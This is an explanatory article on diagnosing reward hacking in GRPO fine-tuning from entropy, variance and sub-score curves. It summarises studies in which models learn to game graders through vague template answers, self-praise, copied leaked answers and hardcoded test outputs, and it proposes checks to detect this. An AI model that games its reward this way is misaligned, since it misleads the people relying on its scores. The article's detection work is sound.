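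Policy concentration occurs when a model puts most of its probability on a few answers. It can be tracked using next-token entropy, averaged over tokens and prompts, together with KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. If KL rises while entropy holds steady, the model has changed what it writes without narrowing it, but if entropy falls as KL rises, its answers are becoming more alike.

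Ghosh and colleagues computed all four curves for their three models on GSM8K. Early in training, almost every prompt gave a usable advantage. More prompts collapsed later, most visibly for DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, where a substantial share eventually gave no training signal. Entropy fell and KL rose in every run. DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat again changed the most and the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model the least, with Nemotron-Mini-4B in between. The paper describes these trends in words and plots but gives no percentages.

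The results are hard to interpret as a warning. Ghosh and colleagues treat a collapsed share near zero as healthy, but a model that mastered GSM8K would have a share near 100%. They do not compare the observed share with the share that the success rate alone would produce. DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, which had the strongest signs of collapse, also improved on GSM-Plus.

Their test on the variance curve is also flawed. They expect the curves for four and 16 answers per prompt to overlap once they divide the variance by the group size. But if the spread of scores is the same in both runs, this division puts the curves about a factor of four apart, so only a change in either curve over time is informative. The collapsed share also depends on group size. At a success rate of 0.8, it is 41% with four answers and 3% with 16, so it can be interpreted only by comparing it with the value the formula predicts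 for that group size.

Ghosh and colleagues consider falling entropy harmless after the reward has levelled off. If entropy falls earlier, they see a risk that their equations, which describe the model by its average reward alone, will stop fitting the run. An early fall in entropy is not by itself a sign of grader exploitation, because it often happens in training without exploitation too.

### How much honest training narrows the answers

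AWS describes a policy entropy between 0.8 and 1.1 as healthy in its own GSM8K run. It expects a gentle decline to a stable plateau and warns that a sharp drop to near zero typically means the model has collapsed into repeating a single response. Other GRPO runs end far below that range. *ReCo* (2026) reports a final-step entropy of 0.0409 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with ordinary GRPO, and 0.1636 with the paper's own method for preserving variety.

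Eight long answers will not necessarily be word-for-word the same when entropy per token is near zero. An average of 0.04 per token adds up to about 16 over a 400-token answer. If the logarithms are natural, that is as much uncertainty as a choice among millions of equally likely texts. Most of those texts may differ only in small details, and *ReCo* did find a wider range of reasoning approaches under its own method. Short answers can be identical because the total entropy over a few tokens is small.

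Entropy tracks the variety of the text. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), entropy and the variety of word sequences in the answers fell together as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with GRPO, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Entropy fell faster on prompts from the same domain as the training data than on others, so a customer who measures it only on prompts like those in the job will see the steepest decline.

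Losing variety seems to do little harm in most of these runs. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary GRPO with two versions that limit the fall in entropy. Across three further base models, the limits changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points in every comparison, usually upwards. One of those models, InternLM, repeatedly collapsed during ordinary GRPO training, so a steep fall in entropy isn't always safe. Researchers who propose a remedy for entropy collapse have a reason to choose settings where ordinary GRPO collapses, so their results may show more collapse than a typical job would.

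The way GRPO learns explains part of the collapse. *Back to Basics* (2026) attributes it to GRPO repeatedly reinforcing the answers the model is already most confident in. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) adds a reason why habits could spread between prompts. A language model represents each context as a vector, or list of numbers, and these vectors point in similar directions even for unrelated texts. Their average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B.

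Because of this overlap, part of each update raises the probability of a rewarded token in almost any context, not only the one where it earned the reward. Another part depends more on the context and can counteract this. Tomihari's argument still suggests that, as an ordinary side effect of training, responses to different prompts will share some openings and layout. A common opening phrase is therefore not enough to show that a model has stopped answering the question.

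### Nearly every answer scores 0.75

Variance is more informative when scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 than when they are pass/fail, because the mean no longer determines it, even approximately. If the mean is 0.75, the variance can be anything from 0, when every answer scores 0.75, to 0.1875, when three-quarters of the answers score 1 and the rest score 0.

Two hypothetical training runs start from the same model and use the judge that scores the Copernicus explanations in quarter points. The shares in the table are invented and, for simplicity, are the same for every prompt.

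| Judge's score | Before training | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 40% | 96% |
| 1 | 20% | 35% | 2% |
| Mean | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Groups of eight with identical scores | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 72% |

The reward curves would end at the same height. In run A, the model writes better explanations than before but still makes mistakes. In run B, it might have found a safe answer to every question, such as "The company's security policy covers this requirement, and Copernicus follows it." A lenient judge could call this accurate but incomplete and give it 0.75 each time.

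Training could easily settle on the vague sentence, which scores 0.75 every time, while the untrained model's specific explanations average 0.59 because some contain errors. GRPO makes the vague sentence more common. Once nearly all the answers use it, the scores within most groups are identical, so the model learns nothing from them, and it rarely writes the specific explanations that could have scored 1. If experts would give the vague sentence 0.3, then 0.45 of its score is grader bias.

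If the model is exploiting the grader, its answers should also become more alike. Answers about encryption, passwords and audits would share a sentence where each should state a different fact. To check, the customer can take one answer to each of 50 prompts, remove the required JSON fields, and count how many contain the same sentence or the same headings. Doing the same count on the untrained model's answers gives a baseline. In Su's hacked run, this count would have found the "Key context" heading.

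A swap test shows whether the judge's scores depend on the question. The customer submits each explanation as the answer to a different question and runs the training grader again. If the average falls from 0.75 to 0.10, the explanations contain something specific to their own questions, and the judge is checking for it. If it stays near 0.70, the judge is rewarding text that would fit any question. The test misses templates padded with words copied from the question, because these lose points after a swap even though they still explain nothing. Reading ten of the answers would reveal the padding.

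Not every job with this pattern has a bad grader. The judge may score every accurate answer 0.75 instead of 1, for example because its prompt asks for a document that the policy never mentions. Expert answers would then score 0.75 as well. A broken judge prompt could also return 0.75 for almost any answer, including deliberately wrong ones.

Honest hedging can produce this pattern without any bias. Suppose the task is to estimate the probability that a client will renew a contract, and the grader gives 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a renewal and 0 otherwise. If half the clients renew and the prompts contain nothing that predicts which, the best possible answer is always 0.5, which scores 0.75 on every prompt. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) found a similar tendency in models trained to predict numbers. Under a squared-error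 reward, sampled predictions fell on both sides of the true value less often than under a reward designed to preserve their spread, and entropy was also lower. A customer with a forecasting task should therefore ask how well an expert could do from the same prompt before suspecting the grader.

A Bedrock customer can build such a table from logged scores, and SageMaker's shares of high, medium and low rewards would give a rough version. In run B, 96% of answers would fall into one band, while run A's would spread over at least two, though the spread could be easy to miss if AWS puts 0.75 and 1 in the same band and few of run A's answers score lower.

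### When the variance rises instead

AWS's SageMaker guide lists a large increase in reward variance as a sign of instability but doesn't mention a decrease. Its Bedrock guide explains that when similar inputs get widely different scores, the training signal is noisy, the reward curve becomes jittery and the loss swings. AWS advises customers to make the reward function deterministic, clip extreme scores and standardise rewards within each batch. If variance collapses instead, there are no differences between scores left to learn from, and standardising identical scores does nothing.

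Some increases in variance are harmless. On a pass-or-fail task, variance grows from 0.09 to 0.25 as the success rate climbs from 10% to 50%, then falls as the rate climbs further. AWS's GSM8K job started at 0.56, so its variance should have fallen from about 0.25 to 0.08 by the time the reward reached 0.91. Above 50%, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward can rise only if the mean drops, and the customer would notice that on the reward curve.

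A new strategy can also push the variance up and then down as it spreads. In the invented example of the model whose ordinary answers earned 0.55 while a new strategy earned 0.95, the variance caused by mixing the two is

s(1 − s) × (0.95 − 0.55)²

where s is the share of answers using the strategy. It is below 0.01 at step 200, peaks at 0.04 near step 345 when half the answers use it, and is back to about 0.007 at step 500. So AWS's warning and a worry about collapsed scores could both apply to one event, a hundred or so steps apart. An exploit and a correct method that earn the same scores would produce the same hump.

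A rise in variance while the mean stays flat is harder to explain by learning. Either the judge has become less consistent on the model's current answers, or the model now produces a mix of better and worse answers whose scores average out. Grading each stored answer ten times distinguishes the two. If the total variance within prompts is 0.035 and the variance across repeated gradings of a single answer is 0.030, most of the variance comes from the judge, and the likely fix is a clearer scoring prompt or a lower judge temperature. If the variance across repeated gradings is only 0.002, most of the total variance comes from differences between answers, and the customer should read the high-scoring and low-scoring ones side by side.

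## When the parts of a weighted grader move apart

Jumps, plateaus and falling variance can all be read from the total reward. A customer whose grader has several parts can also compare the curves of the parts. When the total is a weighted sum, its change is

change in total = w₁ × (change in sub-score 1) + w₂ × (change in sub-score 2) + …

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. In the Copernicus job, where both weights are 0.5, suppose that the label sub-score falls from 0.60 to 0.55 during training while the explanation sub-score rises from 0.50 to 0.95. The total changes by 0.5 × (−0.05) + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.20, from 0.55 to 0.75. The reward curve looks like that of a successful job, but the model gets more labels wrong than it did before training.

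OpenAI reports a mean score for each grader in a multigrader and suggests that these curves can reveal when a model is overfitting to one grader. Customers should therefore compare the graders' scores with each other, as well as training scores with validation scores. If a service reports only the combined reward, customers have to compute the sub-scores from stored answers or logs.

A part with a small weight can get worse almost unnoticed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sorts its criteria into those that require an answer to contain something, which carry 90.2% of the weight, and those that check correctness or forbid something, which carry 8.6%. Over training, the share of "contain" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and prohibitions fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the gain is about 13.4 points and the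 loss about 0.2. The loss is consistent with the ratings of three judge models that compared answers without a rubric. They rated the trained model better on completeness and worse on factual correctness, relevance and conciseness.

### Easy parts rise first

Sub-scores also move apart in healthy runs, because models learn some things faster than others. Suppose 70% of answers start with valid formatting and 5% start with correct content, and both follow the growth equation from the section on jumps, with k = 0.02 per step. Formatting reaches 95% after about 105 steps, and correctness after about 294. The gap between the two curves widens from 0.65 to 0.74 over the first 50 steps, then shrinks to about 0.04 by step 300.

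Changing the weights may not alter this order. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often maximises it first whatever its weight. Increasing the weight on the hard objective helps only if the increase makes up for the difference in difficulty, and sometimes it doesn't help even then.

GRPO's advantage calculation probably contributes. It normalises the total score, so each part affects training in proportion to its weight multiplied by how much its scores vary within a group. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes this effect in a model trained on the sum of two rewards, where the reward with the higher variance dominated the signal. In the Copernicus job, a label that is right 60% of the time has a standard deviation of about 0.49 if all prompts are equally hard. In the previous section's example, the judge's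 scores for the untrained model had a standard deviation of 0.31. The label therefore starts with about 1.6 times the influence of the explanation, despite their equal weights.

Once all the answers in a group are correctly formatted, only the other parts of the grader affect their advantages. It is therefore a good sign when the score on a hard part starts to climb as the score on an easy part levels off.

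### A part that lags and a part that falls

A lagging sub-score stays near its starting value while another part rises. The model hasn't gotten worse at the lagging part, so the customer can reasonably wait. The exception is a sub-score stuck at zero, because training can't reinforce answers that the model never produces.

A sub-score that falls below its starting value needs investigating, because the model has become worse at something the customer asked for. The first step is to rule out noise. For a pass-or-fail label, a drop from 0.60 to 0.55 reaches two standard errors only with about 780 answers per checkpoint, or somewhat fewer if both checkpoints answer the same prompts. The rise in the explanation sub-score would be obvious with 50 answers per checkpoint.

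A real fall can still have causes other than exploitation. Liu and colleagues trained models on maths problems with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within a length limit. With ordinary GRPO, the correctness score began to fall after about 400 steps. They call this a partial training collapse and attribute it to the way GRPO normalises summed rewards. When they normalised each reward separately, with the same graders, correctness kept rising. This is fairly good evidence that the graders did not cause the fall, although separate normalisation also changes how much each reward counts.

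Two requirements can also conflict. If a customer rewards both brevity and thoroughness, improving one will probably reduce the other somewhat, and a fall in thoroughness may simply result from the weights the customer chose.

The divergence is more suspicious when the parts depend on the same skill. A model that can explain what the Copernicus policy says about multi-factor authentication should also be able to choose the right label, so learning doesn't account for near-perfect explanations alongside worsening labels. The scoring prompt allows this because it shows the judge neither the question nor the label. A model could write "yes" beside an explanation of why the policy doesn't cover the point, and the judge couldn't detect the contradiction.

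The customer can check by comparing explanation scores for answers with right and wrong labels. If explanations average 0.95 when the label is right and 0.60 when it is wrong, the judge is responding to something related to correctness. If both groups average 0.95, the explanation score no longer depends on whether the label is right, and an expert should read some of the explanations for wrong labels.

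### A grader with a known weakness

In an ordinary job, nobody knows in advance which part of the reward training will exploit. In the biased-judge experiments of *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers did know. In their environment, called CHERRL, the model trains on

biased reward = clean reward + 0.5 × bonus

A judge model scores the answer against the task's criteria to give the clean reward, between 0 and 1. A separate judge call sets the bonus to 1 if it finds one particular irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. Together these are in effect a weighted grader with one worthless part, and the researchers logged the two parts separately.

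The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. On each dataset, separate runs tested four features: particular words, a fixed layout, a warm closing phrase and self-praise. Qwen3.5-27B judged both parts of the grader.

To date the onset of exploitation, the researchers smoothed two measures over five steps and looked for the first step at which both passed a threshold:

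- **Reward gap:** the mean biased reward minus the mean clean reward. Since the bonus is worth 0.5, this is half the share of answers with the feature, and a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of them have it.
- **Shortcut use:** the share of answers with the feature among those with a biased reward of at least 0.99.

They repeated this for 12 combinations of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%. The onset is the step that came up most often, and the range runs from the earliest step to the latest.

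The definition doesn't require the clean reward to fall, so an onset marks the spread of the feature, not a drop in quality. The second measure also favours the shortcut, because an answer with the feature gets into the top group with a clean reward of 0.5, while an answer without it needs a nearly perfect one.

The table lists the six runs in which the model exploited the bonus. The last column gives the trained model's score on IFBench for the instruction-following runs and on HealthBench for the medical runs.

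| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Warm closing phrase | 68 | 68–79 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 36.1 |

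The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench, and models trained on the clean reward alone scored 33.3 and 47.4. All three models that exploited the bonus on VerInstruct ended up worse than the untrained one. On HealthBench, only the self-praise model did, while the other two improved slightly on the untrained model but gained much less than the clean run. A run that exploits the grader can still make some real progress, so comparing the final model with the untrained one would have missed the problem in two of the six runs.

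Scores on general benchmarks were less clear. The exploiting models scored lower than the untrained model on WritingBench, but so did the models trained on the clean reward.

The two settings without exploitation were a warm closing phrase on VerInstruct and a fixed layout on HealthBench. The researchers explain that the feature was too rare there. This would fit the growth equation, but they did not test it by training for longer.

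### How fast the feature spread

Once exploitation had begun, shortcut use rose by at least 40% (probably percentage points) within 100 steps in every exploiting run except the one that rewarded a fixed layout. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, it rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111, which corresponds to a k of about 0.10 per step in the growth equation. In the fixed-layout run, it took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, a k of about 0.004.

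The researchers' explanation is that the layout was harder to write. When they asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the particular words in 100% of 300 attempts, the warm closing in 98.7%, self-praise in 95% and the layout in only 66%. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on a single slow run.

They also varied the size of the bonus. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for particular words on HealthBench, and from step 316 to step 262 for the layout on VerInstruct. The layout then took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% at every bonus size. The words took 29 steps to spread from 20% to 60% with the smallest bonus and 18 to 20 steps with the larger ones. A customer who cuts the weight of a suspect grader may therefore delay an exploit without preventing it.

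### Features that come with good answers

The onsets range from step 68 to step 478, although every feature earned the same bonus. To explain the difference, the researchers looked at the first 60 steps, before any onset, and calculated an odds ratio for each run:

odds ratio = (odds of the feature among good answers) / (odds of the feature among other answers)

An answer counted as good if its clean reward was above 0.5. An odds ratio of 1 means a feature is equally common in good answers and the rest. Self-praise on VerInstruct had an odds ratio of 0.53. At that ratio, a feature that appears in 10% of good answers would appear in about 17% of the others.

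On VerInstruct, the odds ratios were 0.53 for self-praise, 0.86 for the layout and 1.09 for particular words. On HealthBench, they were 0.57 for self-praise, 0.91 for particular words and 1.02 for the warm closing. Within each dataset, features with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets. This is probably because training for good answers also reinforces features that tend to appear in them, making those features more common before the bonus has had much effect. When a feature appears mostly in poor answers, training for quality makes it less common, and the bonus has to outweigh that effect.

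The evidence is suggestive at best. If odds ratios had nothing to do with onsets, two sets of three runs would both be perfectly ordered by chance one time in 36. The researchers write that the pattern also holds for the other bonus sizes, but their figures show the opposite. With a bonus of 0.3, the HealthBench run had the lower odds ratio (0.79 against 0.88) but a much earlier onset (133 against 316), and the same happened with a bonus of 1.0. These comparisons cross two datasets, which may differ in other ways. The highest odds ratios are also barely above 1, so the results mostly show that features associated with *bad* answers are slow to spread.

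If the pattern is real, the exploits that start earliest are the hardest to see in the sub-scores. Suppose that over the first 100 steps the clean reward rises from 0.45 to 0.55 and the share of answers with the feature rises from 10% to 40%. The biased reward gains 0.10 from quality and 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 from the 0.5 bonus for the feature. Exploitation accounts for 60% of the gain, but both parts rise, as they would in a healthy run. They diverge only later, when quality stalls and the feature keeps spreading.

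A customer can look for such features before training. An expert sorts the untrained model's answers into good and poor, and the customer checks which habits, such as headings or a polite last line, are more common in the good ones. If an edit test then shows that the judge rewards one of these habits on its own, the model will probably pick it up early in training.

### Parts that rise together

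CHERRL's parts could separate because only one of them had the weakness. Many customers instead have one judge model score several parts, and a weakness in that judge can then inflate them all. Splitting each sub-score into quality and bias, as before, gives

difference in gains = (q₁ gain − q₂ gain) + (b₁ gain − b₂ gain)

where the subscripts stand for the two parts. If the bias grows equally in both, it cancels. Suppose a customer replaced the Copernicus explanation score with separate scores for accuracy and completeness, both from GPT-4o. A confident sentence about the Security Portal could raise both by 0.3, and the two curves would stay together throughout.

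*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) shows that judges often give credit for content an answer lacks. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 training answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever satisfied it, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Most of the credit therefore did not depend on the required content, so an answer full of safe, general remarks could earn points on many criteria at once.

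*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured, every 25 steps of full training runs, the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

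They then sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36.0%, the answer met only some of a criterion's requirements. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer had left unstated, and in 29.4% it accepted a loose match. These proportions barely changed during training, even as the number of wrong credits grew. Because the judge's errors didn't concentrate in one kind of mistake, exploited criteria would probably rise together, though they didn't test this.

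To catch bias that grows in all the parts at once, a customer needs a second check on each part. Every 20 steps, Yang and colleagues calculate an overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and a stronger judge rejects. Calculating this fraction separately for each part would reveal the bias even when the parts' curves never separate. It also helps if code can score at least one part, or if the customer adds a zero-weight grader.

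### Products and minimums

With a weighted sum, points from one part can make up for points lost in another. OpenAI's multigrader formulas also allow multiplication and functions such as `min`, so a customer can prevent some of these trade-offs. The table compares three formulas for the Copernicus job, where c is the label score and e is the explanation score. Because c is 0 or 1, min(c, e) gives the same result as c × e.

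| Answer | 0.5c + 0.5e | c × e | c × (0.5 + 0.5e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, perfect explanation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right label, half-good explanation | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Right label, worthless explanation | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong label, perfect explanation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last formula follows Liu and colleagues' recommendation to count an easy reward only if the answer has met the harder requirement. It leaves the score of every correctly labelled answer unchanged and removes the reward for a polished explanation of a wrong answer. It keeps the expert ceiling from the earlier example at 0.86, while the product lowers it to 0.72.

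Even if the grader multiplies the label and explanation scores instead of adding them, the total can still rise while the parts diverge. If the two scores vary independently, the mean product is the product of the means, so the change described at the start of this section would take the total from 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 to 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52, a slightly larger rise than under the sum. Correcting a label always adds 0.5 under the sum, but under the product it adds the answer's explanation score, so the reward for correcting labels grows from about 0.50 to 0.95 as the explanations improve.

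The curves also have to be read differently when the grader multiplies the scores, because the mean total then depends on which scores occur together. With a pass-or-fail label, dividing the mean total by the mean label score gives the average explanation score among correctly labelled answers. Here that is 0.52/0.55, or about 0.95, the same as the average over all answers. Explanations of wrong labels must therefore score about as well as explanations of right ones, and the customer can work this out from the curves alone.

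The minimum behaves differently when every part gives partial credit. An answer with sub-scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 gets a reward of 0.4, and would still get 0.4 if the 0.9 dropped to 0.6. Sub-scores above the lowest can fall without reducing the reward, so a falling sub-score under a minimum may only mean that another part is setting the reward.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether replacing a sum helps. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions for 300 steps and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, and appropriateness was its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which were not used in training. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

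| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, with a condition that voids each one | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| All criteria rewritten as a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, but all the trained models in the table remained well below the untrained one. Most of the loss came early. In a separate set of runs with the weighted sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8.

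The weighted sum already allowed this trade before training started. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured the change in the weighted sum. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice subtracted only 0.9, about as much as the score moved when they only paraphrased an answer. A customer can run the same test on any multigrader by separately making one superficial edit and one harmful edit to 100 answers and comparing the effects on the total.

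Stricter formulas give the model less to learn from. When all the criteria formed a single group, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets of eight answers. In the Copernicus job, multiplying the scores would give zero to every answer with a wrong label, so a model that rarely gets the label right would learn almost nothing about writing explanations.

A stricter formula also doesn't help if one judge supplies all the scores and overrates them all. Fan and Yoon's method has the judge score each criterion three times, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether there is support for it, and then takes the minimum. A judge that overlooks missing content could get all three wrong, so Fan and Yoon add a separate reward that doesn't come from the judge. A small reader model, Qwen3-1.7B, answers multiple-choice questions using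 only the trained model's response, and the reward depends on how many it gets right. Their full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical question-answering benchmark, by 6 to 20 points over ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge. The method also changes the training prompts, the weights and the wording of the criteria, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from taking the minimum.

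## Exploitation that barely shows on the reward curve, and tools that look further

All four signs appear only when an exploit spreads far enough and fast enough to move an average. The reward curve can look like that of a run without exploitation if the exploit spreads too slowly, is already common in the untrained model, or works on only a few prompts.

### Exploits that spread slowly

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to make models exploit their graders and found it harder than expected. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The easiest is to insert a particular string as a comment, and one of the harder ones is to alter the inputs from which the checker computes its expected outputs. Each type comes with a flawed checker that it can fool, while a secure checker measures real success. The reward gap is the difference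 between the rewards from the two checkers.

The team trained mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models and tried many training set-ups. Unless prompted to look for exploits, the models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all. In the run that EleutherAI plots, the reward gap grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent exploits were honest attempts with bugs, which passed because the flawed checker had too few tests.

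A customer with only the flawed checker would see reward climb steadily, mostly because of real progress. Most answers don't use an exploit, so their scores keep varying, and a checker that returns one score gives the customer no component scores to compare.

In the CHERRL experiments, the fixed layout also spread slowly, probably because it was hard for the model to write. At the pace measured between 20% and 30% of answers, the layout would need about 1,100 steps to go from 10% of answers to 90%. With a bonus of 0.5, this spread would add less than 0.004 to the mean reward every ten steps, far below the ordinary variation between batches.

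The speed also depends on the task. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths and programming prompts that leaked the answer in a disguised hint. Exploitation reached 92% by step 20 on maths but took until step 300 to reach 81% on programming. Between step 20 and the end of the programming run, the model's accuracy on test problems with the hint rose from 49.5% to 81.9%, while its true accuracy fell from 19.6% to 16.2%, a drop of about one standard error on 271 problems. True accuracy alone would have looked flat, so only the widening gap between the two scores revealed the exploit.

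### Exploits the untrained model already uses

A jump in reward requires a strategy that starts out rare. In the invented example from the section on jumps, ordinary answers earn 0.55, answers that use an exploit earn 0.95, and k is 0.02 per step. If half of the untrained model's answers already use the exploit, the reward starts at 0.75 and reaches 0.93 after 150 steps. The curve is steepest at step 0 and then flattens, as in many healthy runs.

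Multiple-choice questions are prone to this kind of exploitation, because a model that guesses among five options is right a fifth of the time without any reasoning, and it can guess from the first step of training. *Gradient Fingerprints* includes a run on AR-LSAT, a set of logic questions from law school admission tests, in which GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning behind the model's answers was sound. The paper compares 226 exploiting and 32 sound responses at step 5, and 201 and 47 at step 10. If those were all the correct answers in the sample, the exploitation rate was 88% at step 5 and 81% at step 10. The paper describes a gradual rise to 78.3% at step 30, which doesn't fit those counts, so the counts may come from a selected sample.

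*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why a grader that checks only the outcome gives no warning. Such a grader assigns the same score to very different answers. A careful deduction and a lucky guess with invented reasoning both earn 1, so neither the variance nor the sub-scores can separate them.

Comparing the *change* in reward with the change in an independent score also misses bias present at the start. If the reward begins at 0.75 and expert grades of the same answers average 0.50, the grader is already 0.25 too generous, even if both numbers then rise together. To catch this, the customer has to compare the levels of the two scores before training, with both on the same scale.

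### Exploits that work on only some prompts

Suppose one prompt in ten leaks its answer and the grader is pass-or-fail. The model starts with a success rate of 0.50, legitimately improves to 0.70 on the other prompts, and learns to copy the leaked answers every time. The mean reward ends at 0.73 instead of 0.70. With 128 prompts per step, the difference of 0.03 is about the size of the batch noise.

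The leak increases the share of prompts whose answers all get the same score, but it doesn't show in the height or shape of the reward curve. If each prompt has eight answers and all prompts are equally difficult, a success rate of 0.70 puts that share at 5.8%, and the leak raises it to 15.2%. Real prompts differ in difficulty, which hides the effect. In Bay and Yearick's maths problems, the share was 43% without any training, and the same leak would raise it only to about 49%.

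Per-prompt scores are more useful here. The customer can list the validation prompts that went from mixed results to passing every time and look for something they share that the others lack. This works only if some validation prompts contain the leak.

### Predicting when an exploit will take over

A customer can't always tell from the untrained model's exploitation rate when exploitation will become common. Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs of Qwen3 models on LeetCode problems, covering 33 recipes (combinations of model, prompt order, learning rate and other settings). In one comparison, the model that exploited the grader more before training took substantially longer to reach onset, the step at which half of its answers exploit the grader.

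Onset also varied widely between recipes that started from the same model, and between repeats of a single recipe. The researchers forecast a run's onset from five other runs of the same recipe. Excluding one recipe with no error, the average error ranged from 9% when the easiest prompts came first to 45% when the most exploit-prone prompts came last.

SimHack, their simulator, predicts a spread of onsets. The growth equation for jumps has one constant rate for the whole model. SimHack instead tracks each training prompt and lets the rate depend on which answers a step happens to sample:

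1. It starts from the shares of correct, exploiting and other answers that the untrained model gives to each prompt. The researchers estimated these from 1,024 samples per prompt.
2. It simulates a training step by drawing random outcomes from those shares for the scheduled prompts, and converts their rewards into advantages as GRPO does.
3. It shifts the log-odds of correct and exploiting answers on every prompt, including prompts outside the batch.
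4. It continues to the end of the run, and repeats the whole simulation 100 times.

Leaving out a smoothing term, the shift in step 3 is

Δ_next = (1 + ηA) × Δ + ηb

where Δ is the total change in a prompt's log-odds since training began and η follows the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens a change that has already built up, and b adds a new one. SimHack computes both from the batch. For each prompt it learns one short list of numbers for its influence on other prompts and another for their influence on it. An exploit that succeeds on one problem can therefore become more common on problems the model hasn't yet seen in training.

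The researchers fitted these numbers to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter one. SimHack's median error was 11.3%. This includes one recipe with zero error, where the model probably never reached onset. Runs that never reach onset are counted as reaching it at their last step. Without the zero-error recipe, the median error is 12.9%, still about half that of the five real runs.

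Deng and colleagues designed prompt orders meant to delay exploitation, used SimHack to select four, and trained real models with them. The 96.6% figure in the abstract is how much later onset came, on average, than with four standard orders (random, easiest first, exploit-prone first and exploit-prone last). An onset at step 100 would move to about step 197. This somewhat overstates the benefit of the new orders if some of the standard ones are bad choices, and the easiest-first order did reach onset earlier than many others. The researchers' own ideas about ordering also deserve part of the credit, since SimHack only chose among them.

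Delaying the onset of exploitation helps if the training run ends first. With the selected orders, the rate of correct, non-exploiting answers just before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms, so the delay didn't hurt learning.

SimHack can also rank prompts by how strongly an exploit on one spreads to others. In the runs whose grader also accepted programs that passed only the printed examples, the top-ranked prompt had produced a program that returned fixed answers for a few inputs and 0 for the rest. Such programs were rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but they later dominated training. The paper shows no run with the top-ranked prompts removed, so the ranking identifies only possible sources of the exploit.

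To use SimHack, a customer must already be able to label each answer as exploiting or not, so it can help schedule checks for a known exploit but can't discover an unknown one. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours and one large run about 49, so simulation uses less compute than large runs once a customer wants to compare three or more recipes.

### An agent that reads the training log

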